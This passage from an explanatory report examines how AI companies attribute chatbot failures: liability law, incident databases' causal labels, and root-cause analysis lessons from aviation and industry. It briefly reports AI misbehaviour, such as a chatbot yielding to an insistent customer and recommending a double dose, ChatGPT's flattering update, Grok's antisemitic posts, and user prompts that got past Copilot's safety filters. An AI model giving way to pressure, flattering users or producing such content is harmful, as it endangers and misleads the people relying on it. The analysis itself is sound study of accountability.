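The same explanation can therefore be safe for a company in a negligence case but dangerous in a product liability case. xAI's head of legal affairs called Grok's antisemitic posts "a bug, plain and simple". That statement would not help a plaintiff much in a negligence case, because it doesn't show whether anyone was careless, but in a product liability case it would come close to admitting a defect.

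Decision attribution is risky in both. Courts generally allow a company's own statements as evidence against it, so a plaintiff's lawyer could read a jury OpenAI's admission that releasing its flattering update was "the wrong call." Admitting that a decision was wrong does not amount to admitting negligence, since careful people make mistakes too, but it spares the plaintiff from having to prove that a better option existed.

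Courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot is a product. Until they do, a cautious lawyer reviewing a company's public statement will probably cut anything that could support a claim, whether or not that claim treats the chatbot as a product.

In California, accident victims and their families cannot use a company's expression of sympathy to them to prove that it was liable. This protection does not cover an admission of fault in the same message. A company can therefore express sympathy and deny responsibility with little legal risk, and Jimenez Barreto and colleagues found that this combination did much better than a cold denial. Choi's results suggest that a full apology would do more for the company's reputation, but only the sympathetic part would be protected.

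### Misuse and foreseeability

Under product liability law, a manufacturer must design for foreseeable misuse. If people can be expected to stand on a chair, it should hold their weight. Someone injured through foreseeable misuse can still win, although a jury may reduce the damages. To defeat the claim completely in California, the manufacturer must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and should therefore be considered the sole cause of the harm.

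A company gains most by describing the user's behaviour as both bizarre and the decisive cause of the harm, which explains some of the language in court filings that sounds strange to outsiders. OpenAI's answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, for example, listed "unforeseeable use" next to misuse.

A company can also weaken this defence by learning about its users. If its researchers report that many people confide in the chatbot at night, or that a certain phrase gets past the filters, the report is evidence that the company could foresee these things. Adam Raine had already died when OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, but a plaintiff in a later case could cite it.

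Ignorance is not a reliable defence either, because liability depends on what the company could reasonably have foreseen, and a jury may decide that it should have looked. Still, a dated internal memo about a particular danger is much stronger evidence than a general argument that somebody should have thought of it. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to avoid writing down the kind of knowledge that would help them prevent the next incident.

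Blaming users in public has a similar effect over time. When Microsoft attributed Copilot's cruel replies to prompts that users had crafted to bypass its safety systems, it also publicly acknowledged that it knew people wrote such prompts. It would have trouble calling the next one unforeseeable.

### Dividing the damages

Even when blaming misuse doesn't clear a company of liability, it can still save the company money through comparative fault, the rule that divides damages according to each party's share of the blame. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes the principle from the state's general negligence statute, under which people are liable for injuries they cause by lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the victims brought the injury "upon themselves".

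In the earlier example, a pharmacy chain's chatbot told an insistent customer to double a dose. Suppose the customer sues for negligence and a jury values the harm at $1 million, with $400,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $600,000 for pain and suffering. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the chain, 25% to the contractor who wrote the system prompt and 15% to the customer.

Subtracting the customer's own share leaves $340,000 for the bills and wages. California lets the customer collect all of that from either defendant, so the chain must pay the full $340,000 if the contractor is bankrupt. For pain and suffering, each defendant pays only its own share, so the chain pays 60% of $600,000, or $360,000. The chain therefore owes at most $700,000.

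If the chain's lawyers persuade the jury to move ten percentage points of fault from the chain to the customer, the maximum falls to $600,000. Moving the same ten points to the contractor saves at least $60,000, and more if the contractor can pay its part of the bills. When the contractor has no money, blaming the customer is therefore worth more to the chain than blaming the contractor. The chain gains nothing by discussing its own decision to switch off the transfer to a pharmacist, because that would increase its share of the fault.

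Blaming a supplier is less useful in a product liability case. Companies that supplied the same defective product generally cannot limit what they owe the victim to a share of the damages for pain and suffering, so the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. The companies can argue afterwards about who should reimburse whom.

It is also harder to blame a child. A California jury compares a child's behaviour with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience, so a 16-year-old's breach of the terms of use should count for less than an adult's.

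### Whose words are they?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a stranger posts a lie about you on a social network, you can usually sue the stranger but not the network.

A chatbot company that wants this protection has to present the harmful content as somebody else's. It could point to the user who typed the prompt or the website the chatbot summarised. Google's explanation that its advice to eat rocks came from a satirical article would fit this argument, and so would X's claim that prompting Grok for an illegal image is like uploading one.

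The argument's obvious weakness is that anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content legally counts as a provider of it. A search engine that quotes a web page passes on someone else's words, but a chatbot usually writes a new sentence, and Grok made a new image. Lawyers still dispute how far the protection covers generated material. The case for protection is strongest when the chatbot repeats a source closely and weakest when it makes up something that no user or website supplied.

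A company that relies on Section 230 also has a reason to avoid explaining the technical cause of an incident. If it explains in a blog post how its training or system prompt produced the harmful answer, it has described its own part in creating the content.

### Can a later repair become evidence?

People who sue a company over an injury often want to point out that it fixed the problem afterwards. American courts restrict this evidence because a company might otherwise leave a danger in place to avoid looking guilty. In California, a plaintiff cannot use a later repair to prove negligence.

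However, the state's Supreme Court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this restriction does not apply to strict product liability. It reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a defective product unimproved, because it would then face many more lawsuits. Federal courts, by contrast, do not allow later repairs as proof of a product defect. Both may allow the evidence for other purposes, such as rebutting a company's claim that a safer design was impossible.

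The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product could therefore affect what evidence a jury sees, as well as the standard of care. If the Raines' product liability claims go to trial in state court, their lawyers may be able to show the jury the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. If only the negligence claims survive, OpenAI could probably prevent them from using those controls as proof of fault.

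The *Ault* court's reasoning applies well to chatbots. A company with hundreds of millions of users would be reckless to leave a known danger in place just to keep the repair away from one jury, so the rule probably doesn't stop many repairs. It may do more to stop companies from explaining them. Many federal courts protect the repair but not the investigation that led to it. A company that quietly changes its filter is then safer than one that makes the same change and publishes a postmortem on why the old filter failed.

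### California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI

In October 2025 California adopted AB 316. Under this law, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may no longer argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*). Assemblymember Krell, who wrote the law, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" and mentioned cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (Office of Assemblymember Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025)).

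California's ban on the autonomous AI defense covers less than the publicity suggests. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of any other person or company. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that the bill would not make it easier for victims to prove their case.

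The defence had also posed little threat. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used it successfully. Its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's defence in a Canadian small-claims case, and it took that example from a news report that wrongly attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline.

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, two business groups, objected that courts might read an early version of the bill as barring any evidence about how an AI system behaved. That would have been unfair, because a company might need such evidence to show that its chatbot did not cause the injury. The final law avoids this by expressly allowing evidence about causation.

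The law would stop the pharmacy chain from arguing that it owes nothing because the chatbot decided by itself to recommend a double dose. The chain could still argue that the customer had misreported a doctor's advice, that the contractor wrote a bad instruction, or that nobody could have foreseen that the model would give way under pressure. The last argument is close to the banned one, since both rely on the model having done something unexpected. But it claims that a careful company would also have been surprised, instead of disclaiming responsibility for the model's behaviour. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

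The definition of AI could also matter in borderline cases. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI as a system that can "infer" from its input how to generate outputs. A chatbot that only selects from scripted answers, like the original Tessa, might not meet that definition, although few lawyers would argue that a script had acted autonomously.

AB 316 stops companies from arguing in court that a model acted on its own, which is the most extreme form of technical attribution, but they can still blame users and vendors. The law would have made little difference to the published parts of OpenAI's answer to the Raines, which relied on misuse, foreseeability and Adam's earlier risk factors. It might even encourage companies to blame people a little more often, now that they cannot blame the machine alone. It also applies only to lawsuits, so a company can still tell the press that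 its model acted on its own.

### What a court answer is for

Defence lawyers list every argument that might help, partly because a defendant in California who leaves one out of the answer may lose the right to use it later. They also usually file the answer before the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses, so it would be wrong to read it as the company's considered view of what happened.

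OpenAI's defences do not have to be consistent. It can argue that ChatGPT is a service while also relying on misuse, a defence that belongs mainly to product law. This is ordinary practice, and the plaintiffs can do the same. Their complaint is just as one-sided, because the family's lawyers have no duty to list causes that would help OpenAI.

A company also has a right to defend itself against a claim that may be wrong. Some users deceive chatbots, and some people would have come to harm whatever the chatbot said. If companies avoided these arguments for fear of seeming heartless, courts would have more trouble telling when they are true.

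Even so, a company that must preserve a defence can choose how to word it and what to repeat outside court. OpenAI's lawyers could have kept the argument about misuse without listing five overlapping versions of it. When comparing companies' explanations, statements like OpenAI's blog post about the case deserve more weight than a list of defences, because the company was free to write the post as it liked.

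Lawsuits can also reveal more than any voluntary statement, because plaintiffs can demand internal emails and test results and question engineers under oath. But much of that material stays confidential, and if the parties settle before trial, the company's written answer to the complaint may be the most detailed explanation the public ever gets.

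## What do incident databases record about causes?

An engineer or regulator who wants to compare chatbot failures across companies will probably start with a public incident database. The people and programs that fill these databases work from news articles and seldom investigate incidents themselves. Many of those articles repeat the company's own explanation, so a press officer's account of who was to blame can end up in statistics about why AI fails.

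### From a press statement to an entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six conditions that an event must meet to appear in a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, and a record of it must survive. That record must reach someone who will report it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

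A company's explanation probably matters most when people decide whether an event was an AI failure. If the pharmacy chain from the earlier example tells a local paper that a customer misreported a doctor's advice, the paper may run a story about a careless patient, and nobody will think of sending it to an AI incident database. Famous chatbot incidents are rarely missed this way. Mengesha and colleagues rate an event as very likely to be recorded when an American chatbot produces something shocking, the output goes viral and the company issues a statement. The databases are more likely to miss slow, diffuse harm, especially to people whom English-language media rarely cover.

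The explanation can also change when it is extracted as data. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the reported responses to incidents from one article for each of 9,705 database entries. A second model checked 375 of the extracted statements and judged 86.7% faithful to the article. Most of the others got the action right but dropped the article's hedging or attribution. Such omissions are serious for anyone studying blame. For example, removing "Microsoft said that" from "Microsoft said that users had crafted prompts to get past its filters" presents the company's disputed claim about users as fact.

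### Who fills in the databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers and human editors. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors send in articles they happen to come across. An editor then writes a neutral description of about 500 characters and names the developer, the deployer and whoever was harmed. The database's editorial guide recommends words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" where the facts warrant them.

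None of the standard fields records a cause. The developer and deployer fields come closest, but they show who was involved, not who was at fault. The guide's definition of a deployer also includes anyone who "intentionally used the system in this event". This makes sense for a scammer using a deepfake tool, but if editors took it literally, it would also cover a customer chatting with a shop's assistant.

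Outside groups can add their own sets of labels to the AI Incident Database, whose *List of taxonomies* contains three. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies harms. Another, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), addresses causes. A coder records the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical failure that occurred. The coder also marks each label as "known" or "potential", a sensible way to separate facts from informed guesses. The third set comes from researchers at MIT.

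Few incidents have all of these labels. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted 214 incidents with CSET labels. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the hosted taxonomies covered the full database.

Human curators also run the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, the curators record the developer, the deployer, the system's purpose, what triggered the news coverage, the ethical issues, the harms and the responses, and write a summary. Readers will usually have to look for the cause in that summary.

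The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles into events and passes on those that mention AI, about 1,000 a day. Language models discard the irrelevant ones and sort the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. They then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes the summary and other details from three articles in prominent outlets. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

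The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the model writes the summary when the event enters the database. This favours whatever the company says first. OpenAI published a brief explanation of ChatGPT's flattery on April 29, 2025, and a much better one three days later. If the second had come a week later than it did, the monitor would probably have treated articles about it as a separate event.

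MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to relabel the AIID's articles. It is the only one of the four that gives every incident a causal label.

| Database | Who selects and labels events | What it records about cause |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Volunteers and human editors | Developer and deployer, with technical failures in an optional set of labels |
| AIAAIC | Human curators | Developer, deployer and a written summary |
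| OECD monitor | Language models | Whether the development, use or malfunction of AI led to harm, in a written justification |
| MIT tracker | A language model, using the AIID's articles | AI or human, intentional or unintentional, before or after deployment |

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compared how several of these databases cover AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. It found that the OECD monitor, AIAAIC and the MIT tracker do not require entries to record the mechanism by which an agent failed, although it may appear in the text or in optional labels.

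### Fields that force a choice

The MIT labels have three causal fields, and each incident gets one value in each. The AI Incident Database displays them for 988 incidents.

| Field | Most common value | Next most common | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI, 699 (71%) | Human, 281 (28%) | 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional, 560 (57%) | Intentional, 416 (42%) | 12 |
| Timing | After deployment, 958 (97%) | Before deployment, 22 (2%) | 8 |

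The entity field is defined as who or what "is presented as the main cause". It would be useful for studying how the press explains AI failures, but it is a poor guide to their actual causes. Anyone who sees only a chart could easily mistake the reported cause for the actual one.

The definition of "Human" is also very broad, covering improper use of an AI system, malicious design and a poor choice of training data. A user who abuses a chatbot therefore gets the same label as a manager who released it untested. Technical attribution would usually fall under "AI", and most of the other three kinds of attribution would fall under "Human".

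Coders have to choose one stage for the timing field, even when an incident's cause and its harm occur at different stages. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up clicks to ChatGPT's training before it released the April update, but people encountered the flattery afterwards. Judging by the figures, coders nearly always choose the stage when the harm appeared, so the 2% of incidents coded as pre-release is not a measure of how many were caused by decisions made before release.

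MIT's incident tracker covers much more than chatbots, so its data on intent is harder to apply to chatbot incidents. MIT reports that about half of the incidents in the tracker were intentional, and that the most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos. Scammers nearly always mean to deceive people, so a high overall rate of intentional incidents is no reason to believe a company that accuses users of manipulating its chatbot.

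The tracker's software also leaves its causal labels exposed to commentary in the articles it processes. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the software queries the model twice about each incident. The model first reads the articles, summarises them and assigns the causal labels. It then rates the severity of the harm using only a structured list of harms, because commentary in the articles had led to wrong ratings. Commentary about who was to blame seems at least as likely to mislead a model as commentary about severity.

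Causes can affect which events the AIID treats as related. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes an incident "variant" as an event whose causes, harms and system resemble those of an earlier incident. If one company blames a jailbreak and another blames an update, an editor might not realise that both incidents involved the same fault.

### One pharmacy incident, entered twice

The pharmacy example shows how much can depend on the company's statement, since the chain could truthfully blame either the insistent customer or its own decisions before launch.

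The only article about this incident might quote the chain blaming the customer, or it might report the chain's admission about its own decisions. The labels below are plausible for each version, though another coder could defend different ones.

| Field | The chain blames the customer | The chain blames its own decisions |
|---|---|---|
| AIID description | A customer reportedly told a pharmacy chatbot that a doctor had approved a double dose. It agreed, and the customer was hospitalised. | A pharmacy chain reportedly launched a chatbot without pharmacist review or adequate testing. It recommended a double dose, and a customer was hospitalised. |
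| AIID deployer | The pharmacy chain | The pharmacy chain |
| GMF known technical failure | None | None, since removing the pharmacist was a staffing decision |
| MIT entity | Human | Human |
| MIT intent | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| MIT timing | After deployment | Before deployment |
| MIT risk subdomain | Overreliance and unsafe use | Lack of capability or robustness |
| OECD classification | Incident, through use | Incident, through use |

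The fields that seem most relevant to blame are the least informative. "Human" means the customer in one entry and the chain's managers in the other. The OECD's term "use" is just as ambiguous, because the customer used the chatbot to get advice and the chain used it to save staff time. The statements do change the timing and risk subdomain fields, and a later analyst would probably count both.

If 100 pharmacies had the same chatbot failure, and 80 blamed the customer while 20 blamed their own decisions, a chart would show that 80% of the incidents involved overreliance and only 20% began before deployment. If 20 blamed the customer and 80 blamed their own decisions, the percentages would be reversed. Every incident would be labelled "Human" in both cases, but an official might respond to the first chart with leaflets warning customers not to trust chatbots, and to the second with a rule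 about testing.

This calculation assumes that coders follow the company's account. But a good reporter would also talk to the customer, and a coder can compare versions when several outlets cover a story. The company's influence should therefore be greatest in incidents covered by only one short article.

Labels like these can stay in use long after they are assigned. *RiskNet* (2026), a large dataset built from news reports, labels each incident with an entity, an intent and a time so that others can build benchmarks and assess risk. People who use the dataset may never read the original articles.

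According to MIT, the share of incidents that its tracker attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. The growth of deepfakes could have reduced that share even if more chatbots were malfunctioning, because systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of the reported incidents. The decline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI has become more reliable. Mylius advised readers in 2025 to treat the tracker's trends as illustrative.

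A few entries can account for most of a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for American chatbot conversations in which the system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, which represented two conversations, and 12 for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of the 12 were about individual people, so they explain almost none of that total. The others included safety tests and broader reports, one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. A company that publishes such numbers can look far more dangerous than one that doesn't.

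### The Raine case in the OECD monitor

A company cannot always keep an event out of a database by blaming the user. OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* classes Adam Raine's death as an AI incident, although the summary reports OpenAI's argument that he misused ChatGPT. The OECD's definition helps explain this, because it covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Misuse is a kind of use, so the event would still qualify even if OpenAI's argument is correct.

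The entry contains more than 30 articles, and the model labelled nearly all of them as describing an incident, including many with OpenAI's accusation of misuse in the headline. But it labelled a report by the Japanese news agency Jiji "Complementary Information" because the article did not establish that ChatGPT had caused the harm. It gave the same label to an article in Mexico's *El Universal* that mainly covered the company's defence. These two labels did not change the result because the most common label determines the event's status, but the event might have lost its status as an incident if most outlets had covered the story as these two did.

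The entry does not settle what caused Adam's death either. The model's justification did not follow the company's explanation, but it presented the family's allegation as fact, stating that ChatGPT's information about suicide methods "directly contributed to the harm". No court has decided whether it did. The reasons given for the labels were also inconsistent. They cited ChatGPT's use for some articles and a malfunction of its safeguards for others, although the articles covered the same dispute. One of the articles was about holiday advertising and had nothing to do with the case.

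For a less serious failure, the OECD's monitor largely repeated the company's account. *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* classes the event as a malfunction and notes in its summary that xAI acknowledged a temporary bug. It does not explain what the bug was.

### Do coders agree about causes?

If two people read the same articles and disagree about the cause, statistics built on their labels will be unreliable. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research labelled 10 incidents separately and then settled their differences. MIT compared eight language models' labels with the agreed answers. On the causal fields, every model agreed with those answers more closely, by a comfortable margin, than the reviewers had agreed with each other before their discussion. MIT concluded that causes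 were the easiest thing to classify.

That is encouraging for the software, but it is weak evidence that the labels are true. The reviewers had to rely on the articles alone, so if every article repeats a misleading statement, people and models can all agree and be wrong. Agreement on timing is also easy when 97% of incidents in the database have the same value. The test covered only 10 incidents and three causal fields, or 30 causal ratings per reviewer. MIT plans a larger study and suggests that future versions could score how relevant each category is instead of forcing a single choice.

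*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) covered more incidents, 252 involving AI agents, and had more disagreement. Two labellers working from the same guide differed on at least one label in 134 of the incidents. The labels covered causes and other matters, such as the type of adversary. A third labeller broke most of the ties. When two causes fitted an incident, the guide required labellers to choose the one closest to the agent's decision. This makes labels more consistent but favours the last step before the harm. In the pharmacy example, a rule like that would favour the customer's insistence over a manager's decision months earlier.

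Popchanovska and colleagues tested whether two annotators agreed on how organisations responded to incidents, rather than on what caused them. The annotators chose identical sets of labels for only 81 of 300 entries, but many of the other sets overlapped. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.76, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers found denial or avoidance in only 3.3% to 4.4% of the entries with a recorded response, depending on the database. Companies may shift blame more often than these figures suggest. The researchers meant the category to exclude companies that dispute technical claims while also making repairs, and they meant to count legal defences as litigation. Under those rules, Microsoft's statement about Copilot and OpenAI's answer to the Raines would probably both be excluded. The study also used one article per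 entry, often the first to appear, which may have been published before the company replied.

Engineers can agree more closely about causes when they study production failures directly. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 incidents into four groups: infrastructure, model configuration, operations and the software that runs the model. When engineers labelled 31 of the incidents again, kappa was 0.89. Four broad technical categories are easier to apply than labels about human intent, so the comparison with press-based databases is loose. But the engineers were also classifying failures in a working service, so they did not have to guess the causes from a company's public statement.

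### What companies tell the AI Incident Database

The AIID's editors have tried to obtain better explanations. In 2023 they began tagging official responses, hoping companies would supply the technical details that journalists lack. A response had to come from an organisation allegedly responsible for the system and acknowledge the incident directly. Ideally, it would also explain why the incident happened and how the organisation would prevent another. The AIID's examples include notes on what each one lacks. In its account of a manipulation campaign by an outlet called The BL, for instance, Facebook described its immediate countermeasures but not how it would prevent a recurrence.

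In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Its editors had tagged 163 of those reports, from 48 incidents, as responses. Richards and colleagues read all 638 reports about those 48 incidents and found that only five of the tagged reports met the database's own definition of a response. None contained enough technical detail for other developers to learn from, and companies did not appear to have submitted any of the 163 themselves.

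The five responses included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a report from the company behind a security robot that had run into a toddler in a shopping centre, and a brief statement by Google on X about Gemini's false images. Google gave a more useful explanation in Raghavan's blog post, which described how the company had tuned Gemini for variety. A company with an uninformative response in the database may therefore have published a better one elsewhere.

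The paper gives two different totals, describing the official responses once as five out of 64 reports and elsewhere as five out of 163. The larger total fits its statement that 97% of the tagged reports failed to meet the definition, since five out of 64 would make that figure 92%. The smaller total may refer to a subset, but the paper does not explain it.

Most of the tagged reports were not what the editors had wanted. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. Others contained indirect statements, which a company had made only when a journalist or regulator asked. Richards and colleagues found that these statements often blamed a third party or the user, but did not count how many did. After *Sports Illustrated* published articles under the names of apparently fake authors, its publisher blamed the company that had licensed it the articles, saying that company had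 given assurances that people wrote them. After Epic Systems' software for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, Epic pointed to its customers, saying they could adapt the model to their own practice.

Richards and colleagues also found that knowing who was responsible did not seem to make a response more likely. The same organisation was both developer and deployer in almost 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with responses. One might expect the share to be higher among incidents with responses, since such a company has the most information and cannot blame a separate developer or deployer.

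That comparison gives little reason to think that companies that were both developer and deployer are unusually silent. Only 48 incidents have responses, so the gap between 33% and 45% amounts to about six incidents. Most of the gap also comes from anonymous deepfakes. Editors tagged the public's angry reactions to them as responses, so incidents with no known developer or deployer make up 29% of incidents with responses but only 9.4% of the database. If these incidents are left out, companies that were both developer and deployer account for about 47% of incidents with responses and about 50% of all incidents.

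The data has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Nearly all the articles are in English, and a few prolific contributors supplied a large share of them. In an informal conversation with the researchers, one contributor described stopping the search for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out. A company's explanation may therefore be missing because nobody submitted it.

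### What news articles leave out

The AIID's founders took inspiration from aviation, where public accident reports have helped the whole industry avoid repeating mistakes. Official investigators write those reports after examining the evidence, but the AIID has no investigators. Richards and colleagues cite four similar critiques from 2022 and 2023, which argue that press reports rarely explain enough about how a system was built for another developer to avoid the same failure.

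*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) criticises the AIID and AIAAIC for differences in structure and detail that make their records hard to combine. A common format would make combining them easier, but it could not supply facts that no article contained. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases hold only what someone has reported or volunteered. Developers can collect much fuller information about their own systems, but they have little incentive to share some of it.

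Richards and colleagues accept that the AIID has fallen short of its original purpose, but argue that it is valuable for studying how society reacts to AI failures. For example, its articles about fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey high school show how parents, the school, the police and lawmakers responded in turn. Researchers studying blame can likewise use a database of press reports to find what a company said and who disputed it, as long as they don't mistake the company's explanation for an established cause.

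Public sources can sometimes support a much deeper analysis. Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Carl Macrae of the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including technical faults and organisational and cultural problems. He could do this because regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings, which has not happened for most incidents in the AIID.

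## How does blame affect the search for causes?

The self-driving crash that Macrae studied involved an Uber test car in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) noted that the driver soon faced possible manslaughter charges. Official investigators, however, looked for causes beyond the driver.

A root-cause analysis traces a failure back to conditions that could be changed to prevent it from happening again. Despite the name, there is no single root where the search must end, because an investigator can always ask what led to the earliest event found so far. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson therefore calls the choice of a root cause arbitrary (Leveson (2011), *Engineering a Safer World*).

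### Why investigations stop where they do

Leveson gives several reasons why investigators stop at a particular event when they trace causes backwards. The event may be of a familiar kind, it may break a written rule, or it may be the first in the chain that somebody feels able to correct. Investigators may also stop because they run out of information or because the next step back would embarrass the organisation or its contractors.

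Investigators looking for causes often run out of information when they reach a person. Leveson cites the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen's suggestion that accident reports blame operators so often because it is hard to trace causes back "through" a human. Chatbot incidents present two similar obstacles. The company often cannot find out why the user typed something, and asking the model why it answered as it did only produces more generated text. An investigation can therefore easily stop at "the user manipulated it" or "the model behaved unexpectedly".

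The Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019), a journal for chemical engineers, lists the search for liability among the reasons investigations stay shallow, along with limits on time and resources.

Leveson's best example of the consequences is the DC-10 airliner. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The pilot landed safely. Government investigators and engineers at a subcontractor recommended design changes, but the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and decided that it only had to stop handlers from forcing the door shut. Yet the incident had shown that an improperly closed door could look closed from outside, and that the cockpit warning system could fail.

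In March 1974 the same thing happened to a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. McDonnell Douglas blamed the ground crew again. This time the American regulator ordered changes to every DC-10, and in 1975 it required all wide-bodied jets to withstand a large hole in the fuselage.

Not calling something a cause can also delay a repair that engineers have already designed. Before an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994, killing 264 people, similar incidents had led to a modification of the flight control computers. Nobody had officially called the computers a "cause" of those incidents, so the modification was only recommended. China Airlines put it off until the computers next needed repair, and the plane crashed before it was modified.

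Leveson chose these accidents to make a point, so they cannot show how often a narrow explanation does no harm. The DC-10 case is still strong evidence that one can do harm, because the manufacturer acted on its explanation and the same door design failed again within two years.

### Looking behind the error

In the 1940s, psychologists were already looking for causes beyond "pilot error". US military psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones collected pilots' accounts of 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022). A companion report, the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), analysed 270 errors in reading instruments. Its stated purpose was to find instrument designs that would make pilots more efficient and accidents less frequent.

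Fitts and Jones accepted that the pilots had made mistakes, but they looked for what the mistakes had in common and found that many came from the cockpit's design. For example, pilots confused controls that looked and felt alike. Designers could give those controls shapes that pilots can tell apart by touch, whereas telling pilots to be more careful would have left the controls unchanged.

The accounts came from pilots who survived and were willing to talk, so they do not show how often each error caused a crash. A follow-up, *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989), found that the original categories for control errors also applied well to cars and computers, but the categories for misread instruments applied less well.

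*Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes two approaches to error. The person approach blames individuals for forgetfulness, inattention or moral weakness. The system approach looks at the conditions people work in and tries to build defences against their errors. Ten years earlier, the psychologist James Reason had argued that several disasters began with "delayed-action" failures long before anyone could see an emergency. Each failure was necessary for the disaster, but none was enough by itself (Reason (1990), *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*). A weakness that exists before an incident and makes it possible is called a latent condition.

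Many latent conditions contributed to the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed 2,000 people by the conservative estimates that Leveson cites. The company and the Indian government blamed a worker who had washed out some pipes without a safety disk in place. But inserting the disk was the maintenance department's job, and the company had cut the post of the supervisor who should have overseen the work. To save money, managers had also switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical stable.

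Union Carbide's lawyers later argued that somebody had let the water in on purpose. Leveson replies that sabotage would matter for legal liability but hardly changes why the accident happened, since the refrigeration would have been off either way. Likewise, proof that a user meant to jailbreak a chatbot may settle who deserves blame, but engineers still need to know why the jailbreak worked.

Investigators can find the causes behind a human error by asking why the action made sense at the time. In Leveson's method, they ask this about every party. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies the method to a Comair flight that took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The crew had not checked their compass against the runway heading. But their airport chart did not show the actual taxi route, and the airline had not passed on a local notice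 about the change. One tired controller was covering two jobs because managers had limited overtime. Several of these people believed that somebody else's system would catch the problem.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but protects the technology by taking the blame when it fails.

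One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident much worse by shutting off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a related reading misled them into doing so. News coverage relied on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator, and focused on human error. An Associated Press story mentioned the poor design of control rooms only near the end.

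Chatbot users can end up in the same position. They cannot see the system prompt, the retrieved documents or the settings, and most have no training in how the model works. The comparison is weaker for a person who spends an hour designing a jailbreak, because that person has a good deal of control over the outcome. It fits better when a user asked an ordinary question or an employee made a routine edit that nobody reviewed.

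When companies fix a failure, they may also create a new crumple zone, meaning someone who can be blamed for errors they have little power to prevent. This happens if a firm hires people to approve a chatbot's answers but gives them only a few seconds for each.

### Five places to stop in the pharmacy example

In the pharmacy example, an insistent customer persuaded a chatbot to recommend a double dose. An investigator could stop at any of five causes, and each suggests a different fix.

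| Where the search stops | The repair that follows | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The customer insisted that a doctor had agreed | A warning to confirm doses with a doctor | The next confused customer ignores the warning |
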